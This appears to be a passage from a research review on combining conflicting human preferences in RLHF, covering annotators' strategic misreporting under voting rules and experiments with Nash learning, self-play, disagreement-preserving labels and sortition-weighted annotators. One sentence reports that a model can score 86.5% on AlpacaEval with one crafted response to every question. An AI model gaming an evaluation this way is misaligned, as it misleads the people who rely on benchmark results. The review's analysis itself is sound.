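Annotators who understand how developers combine their answers may gain by answering dishonestly. An and Du therefore treat data collection as mechanism design, in which developers choose incentives, sampling and aggregation rules together to withstand manipulation.

Annotators can easily manipulate averaged rewards by exaggerating. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study methods that fit a separate reward to each annotator before combining them. In one of their examples, response a has a value of ½ on each of two features, and response b has ¾ on the first and 0 on the second. One annotator cares only about the first feature and the other only about the second. If both answer honestly, response a totals 1 and response b totals ¾, so response a wins. If the first annotator pretends to dislike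 the second feature, response a's total falls to ½ and response b wins, which raises that annotator's true utility from ½ to ¾. They also prove that a single dishonest annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for everyone else.

Annotators can't gain by exaggerating in a majority vote between two responses, because each has one vote and can only waste it by lying. With three or more responses, lying can help. In the eleven-annotator example, Kemeny ranks A first, but four annotators rank B≻C≻A. If those four claim to prefer C to B, C beats both A and B by 6 to 5 and wins, so they get their second choice instead of their last. The lie works because honest votes produce a majority cycle. In the five-annotator example, the two who rank A last can't change the winner under Copeland or Kemeny, because the other three ensure that A wins both its comparisons. Borda's winner did change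 in that example when two annotators lied.

When more annotators label the same pair, each has less influence on the result. If 60% of people prefer one response and all but one of the annotators answer honestly, the dishonest one decides the label every time with one vote per pair, 48% of the time with three votes, and 20% of the time with eleven. This matters when a few people supply much of the data. The 115 annotators of HH-RLHF made almost 1,500 comparisons each on average, and a small number of volunteers contributed a large part of OpenAssistant.

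Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any method that rules out manipulation, so that honesty is always an annotator's best strategy, may achieve only 1/k of the best possible average utility, where k is the number of annotators. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which leaves only rules that always follow one person or always choose between the same two responses. If a rule follows one person, that person may pick a response that is worthless to everyone else, even if another response is almost as good for that person and excellent for the rest. For lotteries, a related theorem allows only random mixtures of such rules, so maximal lotteries can also be manipulated.

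When everyone prefers responses closer to their own ideal point on one scale, the median of the reported ideals is less vulnerable to exaggeration than the average. Suppose three people want a bluntness of 0 and two want 1. The average is 0.4, but the two can raise it to 4 by claiming to want 10. The median stays at 0. With these preferences, the median ideal is also the Condorcet winner, so median and majority rules agree.

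Kleine Buening and colleagues extend this idea to linear rewards with many features. Their method estimates each annotator's weights, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under cautious estimates of those medians. The result is still a scalar reward. With d features and n comparisons per annotator, the most an annotator can gain by lying scales with √(d/n). The guarantee assumes that the policy can adjust each feature independently, which is doubtful for text because adding detail usually makes it longer.

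This method needs many comparisons from each annotator, but it doesn't need many annotators to compare the same pair. The median annotator made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment, which is too few to estimate hundreds of weights reliably.

*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes a different defence, against workers who misreport to gain influence or payment. The platform adjusts each worker's weight over time according to the accuracy of their feedback. This makes sense when answers can be right or wrong, but there is no such standard when people differ in values. If a platform measured accuracy by agreement with other workers, people in the minority could gain influence by hiding what they think.

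## What experiments show about model behaviour

Few experiments train a language model on conflicting preferences and then check whether its answers follow the majority. The most direct one uses a single question about favourite colours. Larger studies use self-play methods to train models on ordinary chat data, usually with one AI model as the judge. Others keep the standard training method and change the labels or the annotators.

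### Favourite colours

Maura-Rivero and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model without instruction tuning, to name its favourite colour from red, blue and green. They invented populations with fixed rankings of the colours and drew 2,048 comparisons from each. For each comparison, they picked two colours and one member of the population at random and recorded which colour that member chose.

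They then trained the model in two ways. For RLHF, another copy of Gemma learned a Bradley–Terry reward from the comparisons, and the policy was trained to maximise it. The lottery version used the self-play algorithm SPO. The first population has the same structure as the five annotators, with blue as A, red as B and green as C.

| Population | Answer after RLHF | Answer after SPO |
|---|---|---|
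| three rank blue≻red≻green, two rank red≻green≻blue | red, almost always | blue, almost always |
| the same five people, without green | blue, almost always | blue, almost always |
| three people whose rankings form a cycle | one colour every time | each colour about a third of the time |

The first two rows are the clearest evidence that the Borda theorem predicts what a trained language model does. RLHF chose red although three of the five people ranked blue first, and switched to blue when green was removed.

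The two versions differ in more than the aggregation rule. SPO used the exact vote shares from the dataset, while RLHF used a learned reward. SPO also trained for 30 epochs instead of 4, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. To make SPO explore, the researchers increased a bonus for varied answers and filled a tenth of each batch with an even sample of the three colours. These differences probably don't explain why RLHF settled on red and SPO on blue. Even a perfectly fitted Bradley–Terry reward ranks red first, and a bonus for variety makes it harder to settle on blue.

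The cycle is weaker evidence for the lottery, because a bonus for variety pushes the policy towards giving each answer a third of the time, whatever people prefer. An uneven cycle would be a better test. With the eleven annotators' votes, for example, a policy that follows the lottery should give the three answers 64%, 9% and 27% of the time.

RLHF's fixed answer in the cycle also depends on the absence of a KL penalty. All three colours have the same Borda score, so any difference between their rewards is an error. With about 683 comparisons per pair, sampling error alone would typically put two colours' rewards about 0.06 apart. Without a penalty, the policy gives all its probability to the colour with the highest reward. With β = 10 and a starting model that gives each colour equal probability, a gap of 0.06 would make one colour only about 1.8 times as likely as the other.

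The experiment does not include RLHF trained on majority labels. A reward trained on them would rank blue first, so the first two populations show the effect of following majorities, but only the cycle gives a reason to abandon scalar rewards.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) describes a similar effect with more realistic responses, in which DPO favours medium-length summaries that no type of user strongly prefers. In another of its examples, raising one response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of two other responses.

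### Copeland and Kemeny losses

A literature search found no language model trained with a Copeland or Kemeny loss on people's conflicting votes. Tang and Feng came closest with their variant of the Soft Kemeny loss, but all their labels came from a single reward model.

*LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) uses Kemeny's rule in evaluation. Language models rank one another's answers to each question, and several voting rules combine the rankings. Kemeny's rule matched human rankings more closely and consistently than the alternatives, which included Borda and Copeland. This supports using it to pool noisy judgements of quality, but is weak evidence about how a model trained on divided preferences would behave.

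### Nash learning on summaries

Researchers have tested Nash learning much more often. In 2023, Munos and colleagues trained several policies to summarise text, starting from human comparisons of summaries. PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, then judged the policies' summaries in pairs.

"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" tested six weights, from 0.125 to 0.75, for the reference policy in Nash-MD's opponent. The best version beat the RLHF baseline 59.8% of the time, the worst won 28.4%, and the six averaged 48.3%. Self-play, where the weight is zero, won 48.9%. Self-play aims most directly at the equilibrium of the penalised game, so the equilibrium alone can't explain the best version's 59.8%.

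Munos and colleagues say they wanted to illustrate the method, not prove it superior. They didn't tune the settings of each Nash algorithm separately. RLHF used a reward model while Nash learning used a preference model, and one of these models may have been more accurate than the other.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues also point to a 2024 comparison on the same task, which did tune the algorithms separately. Nash-MD beat a policy trained on a scalar reward 73% of the time, but so did an online version of DPO, which repeatedly trains on new responses from the current policy. Online IPO, which on average makes the same updates as self-play, won 79% of the time against the reward-trained policy and 62% against Nash-MD. The choice of training algorithm therefore mattered at least as much as whether the method aimed at an equilibrium. The comparison favoured the newer methods, because the researchers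 selected those methods' checkpoints by how well they did against the reward-trained policy.

The effects of online training and majority aggregation are hard to separate even in theory. In the five-annotator example, Borda ranks B first only when C is common in the comparisons. A policy trained on the Bradley–Terry reward with β = 10 almost never produces C. If a developer collects new comparisons of that policy's responses and fits the reward again, the second reward ranks A, the Condorcet winner, first. Repeating ordinary RLHF on fresh comparisons would therefore find the Condorcet winner in this example using only scalar rewards.

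### Self-play on chat benchmarks

Most later papers report win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, with an AI model as the judge. According to *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), three rounds of SPPO brought Mistral-7B to a length-corrected win rate of 28.5%. *S-SPPO* (2026), which modifies SPPO to stabilise the self-play, reports 14.7% for the starting model and 30.8% after training.

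In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) cite comparable figures for two Nash methods, Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) and INPO, and for SimPO, a relative of DPO that assumes a scalar reward.

| Method | Starting model | Length-corrected win rate | Assumes a scalar reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Mistral-7B | 28.5% | no |
| S-SPPO | Mistral-7B | 30.8% | no |
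| DNO, original version | a 7B model | 33% | no |
| SPPO | Llama-3-8B | 38.8% | no |
| S-SPPO | Llama-3-8B | 41.0% | no |
| INPO | Llama-3-8B | 42.6% | no |
| SimPO | Llama-3-8B | 44.7% | yes |

The methods used different training data and sources of preferences, so the table isn't a fair comparison of the algorithms. But a method with a scalar reward has the highest figure. Most of these results are from 2024, and all the models are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

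The scores also depend heavily on the judge. *S-SPPO* reports 47.5% for its Llama model with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and this change of judge shifts the score by three times the model's lead over SPPO. Tsai and colleagues cite a demonstration that a model can score 86.5% by giving the same specially crafted response to every question.

A more basic limitation is that a single AI judge doesn't represent a public whose members disagree. A higher win rate shows that the judge picks the policy's responses more often. If the judge's preferences rarely form cycles, dropping the scalar reward corrects little.

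### The same self-play with and without a scalar reward

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) comes closest to isolating the effect of using a scalar reward. It proposes a general preference model, which describes each response with several numbers and can represent cyclic preferences. The researchers trained this model and a Bradley–Terry reward model on the same comparisons, then used each in the same self-play algorithms.

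The two models were tested on four datasets of cyclic preferences built from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses rated by GPT-4. The general model predicted every comparison correctly, while the Bradley–Terry model predicted between 50% and 63% correctly. No scalar reward can get more than two of the three comparisons in a cycle right. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the general model scored 82.3% and the Bradley–Terry model 74.9% when both used a small language model. With a larger one, they scored 91.9% and 90.6%.

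The results for the policies were different. The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had a length-corrected win rate of 23.1%, and ran three rounds each of SPPO and GPO, a variant that uses log-odds as the payoff. Each cell gives the results after the third round, with the Bradley–Terry reward first and the general model second.

| Size of preference model and algorithm | Length-corrected win rate | Uncorrected win rate | Average length |
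|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 40.0% / 36.1% | 42.1% / 45.6% | 2,136 / 2,498 |
| 2B, GPO | 42.2% / 37.7% | 44.2% / 48.3% | 2,151 / 2,582 |
| 8B, SPPO | 42.6% / 39.5% | 40.9% / 41.6% | 1,948 / 2,385 |
| 8B, GPO | 40.4% / 39.0% | 38.6% / 41.5% | 1,969 / 3,249 |

The paper emphasises the uncorrected win rates, which favour the general model in every round. After correction for length, the scalar reward leads in ten of the twelve comparisons across the three rounds, including all four in the table. The general model's policies produced answers 17% to 65% longer, so length probably explains much of their uncorrected lead.

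Self-play with a scalar reward raised the corrected win rate by 17 to 19 points, and the more expressive model added nothing to that. This is good evidence that the gains on this benchmark come mostly from repeated training on the policy's own responses. The training data weren't selected for disagreement, so it remains unclear what would happen with cyclic preferences.

### What drives Direct Nash Optimization

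In 2024, Tsai and colleagues independently rebuilt DNO and tested which parts of it matter. In each round, the model being trained writes five responses to a prompt, and GPT-4o scores these and one of its own from 0 to 6. The procedure generally pairs responses that score at least 5 with responses that score at least 2 points lower, and trains the model on these pairs with the DPO loss.

The length-corrected win rate of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% after three rounds. DPO on a fixed dataset reached 37.0%. Mistral 7B Instruct's win rate rose from 6.8% to 18.4%, while its answers became more than five times as long.

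The theory behind DNO allows cyclic preferences, but this practical version gives each response a single score, which rules them out. These gains therefore can't come from handling cycles, and the experiments don't involve a divided group of annotators.

The timing of the gains suggests the same conclusion. Of the 13.6 points that Llama gained, 7.3 came in the first round, and in Koriyama and Liang's analysis of a simpler algorithm, cycles have no effect that early.

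Competition among the model's own responses also mattered little. The corrected win rate stayed between 43.9% and 46.0%, with no trend, as the number of responses per prompt varied from one to seven. With one response per prompt, the model's answer is compared only with GPT-4o's. Removing GPT-4o's answers from the comparisons was one of three changes that each lowered the win rate by 6 to 10 points.

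GPT-4o was the teacher, the opponent and the final judge, which may have inflated the results. Tsai and colleagues cite evidence that AI judges favour models trained on the judges' own output. When a larger open model from the same family did the scoring, Llama kept 62% of its gain and Mistral 82%. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a few points may be chance.

### Majority labels and labels that keep disagreement

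Developers can also test majority aggregation without changing the algorithm, by comparing models trained on majority labels with models trained on labels that preserve disagreement. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity and four other qualities on a five-point scale. About three people rated each of the 1,761 responses, and raters disagreed in 85% of cases.

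Ali and colleagues used DPO to fine-tune seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on five training sets built from the same toxicity ratings. One set kept every rating, and another kept the majority's rating for each response. The other three used unanimous ratings only, the first person's rating, or the rounded average. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did.

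One possible reason is that a majority vote discards warnings from a minority. If one of three people finds a response toxic, the majority label omits that objection, though it may be worth keeping for safety.

The amount of data is another possible explanation. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings, but a majority vote leaves at most one label for each of the 1,761 responses. The vote also differs from the majority rules in voting theory, because people scored responses individually instead of comparing them. Three people can easily choose three different scores, which leaves no majority.

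The choice of raters also affected the results. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings improved 3.4 percentage points more on toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings improved 5.0 points more than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings improved 4.7 points more than those trained on Black participants'. A higher score doesn't mean that people in the other group would prefer the model, but the differences show that the majority label for the same responses depends on who rates them.

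*VPO* (2024) preserves disagreement in pairwise comparisons. It uses the vote counts to estimate the share of people who prefer each response, then uses that share as the training target. With a uniform prior, for example, a 3–2 vote gives a target of 57%, while a 300–200 vote gives 60%. The paper reports that adding these targets to DPO and IPO improved every measure it used.

When a prompt has only two responses, training on vote shares and training on majority labels favour the same response and differ only in the size of the reward gap. If training on vote shares gave better results on such data, that would suggest that close votes should produce smaller gaps, but it would not show which method works better with more than two responses.

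Training a model on labels that preserve disagreement doesn't guarantee that its output will reflect that disagreement. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compares hate-speech classifiers on posts whose annotators disagreed. A classifier trained on the spread of labels did not significantly outperform one trained on majority labels. A third classifier, which predicted each annotator's label separately and then averaged the predictions, did worst. About 70% of the classifiers' predictions on these posts matched the majority label.

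Averaging separate predictions is close to a vote, so it can remove the minority views that the training preserved. These systems label text rather than write responses, so the results apply only indirectly to chat models. The paper also leaves open whether giving selected groups more weight at the final step would help.

Discarding disputed comparisons changes what a reward model learns. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) trained four reward models, each on its own set of 2,000 comparisons of summaries. One set had the highest agreement between annotators, one had the lowest, one covered a balanced range, and one was selected at random. The model trained on the balanced set was the most accurate on unseen comparisons, and the model trained on the set with the lowest agreement was the least accurate.

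Keeping only the clearest majorities also produced a reward that tracked factual consistency well and coherence less well. With this high-agreement set, the best model's scores had a correlation of 0.75 with expert ratings of factual consistency and 0.35 with ratings of coherence. With the balanced set, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.54. The study varied which comparisons to include, but did not test majority labels against individual votes on the same pairs.

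### Choosing whose votes count

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) changes the group of annotators but not the aggregation rule. It uses sortition, the random selection method of citizens' assemblies, with quotas for seven characteristics such as age, education and religion. The lottery maximizes the smallest chance of selection that any person has, which protects members of scarce groups.

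The method was applied to the PRISM dataset in two versions. One trains only on comparisons from a randomly drawn panel of 145 people. The other uses everyone's comparisons but weights people by their chance of being on such a panel. Two other models were trained, one on the whole dataset without weights and one on PRISM's own representative US sample. All four models started from Llama 3.1 8B and were trained with DPO for the same number of steps.

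Sana and colleagues' test used a 75-clause constitution that about 1,000 American adults had helped write. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 3,000 questions about the clauses and ranked the models' answers to each question five times.

| Training data | People | Comparisons | Approximate passes through the data | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 1st |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2nd |
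| Everyone, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 3rd |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 4th |

The panel model beat the unweighted model 61.8% of the time, and the weighted model beat it 52.0% of the time. In this evaluation, six methods for combining GPT-5.2's rankings, including Borda, Copeland and Kemeny, all put the models in the same order.

Representation may not explain the panel's large lead. Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted version has, on average over possible panels, the same training objective as the panel version, so the two should have performed similarly if demographic balance were responsible. However, training repeated each comparison about ten times as often for the panel model as for the weighted model. When the researchers shortened training on the two small datasets to match how far the models' parameters moved, the models ranked in the same order.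 Even then, training made about 12 passes through the panel data and about 7 through the US-sample data, compared with 2 for the other datasets.

The weighted model's small advantage also has a competing explanation. Weighting made each person's total influence independent of how many comparisons they had made. The unweighted model counted every comparison equally, so people who made more comparisons had more influence. Testing a version that equalised people's influence without using demographics would separate this effect from that of demographic weighting.

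The experiment used only one panel, so it can't show how much the outcome depends on who was drawn. Only 56 of the panel's 145 members were in the United States, although the quotas matched American demographics. Sana and colleagues report no separate results for safety or for minority groups, so it is unclear whether the people the lottery is meant to protect got a model closer to their preferences.
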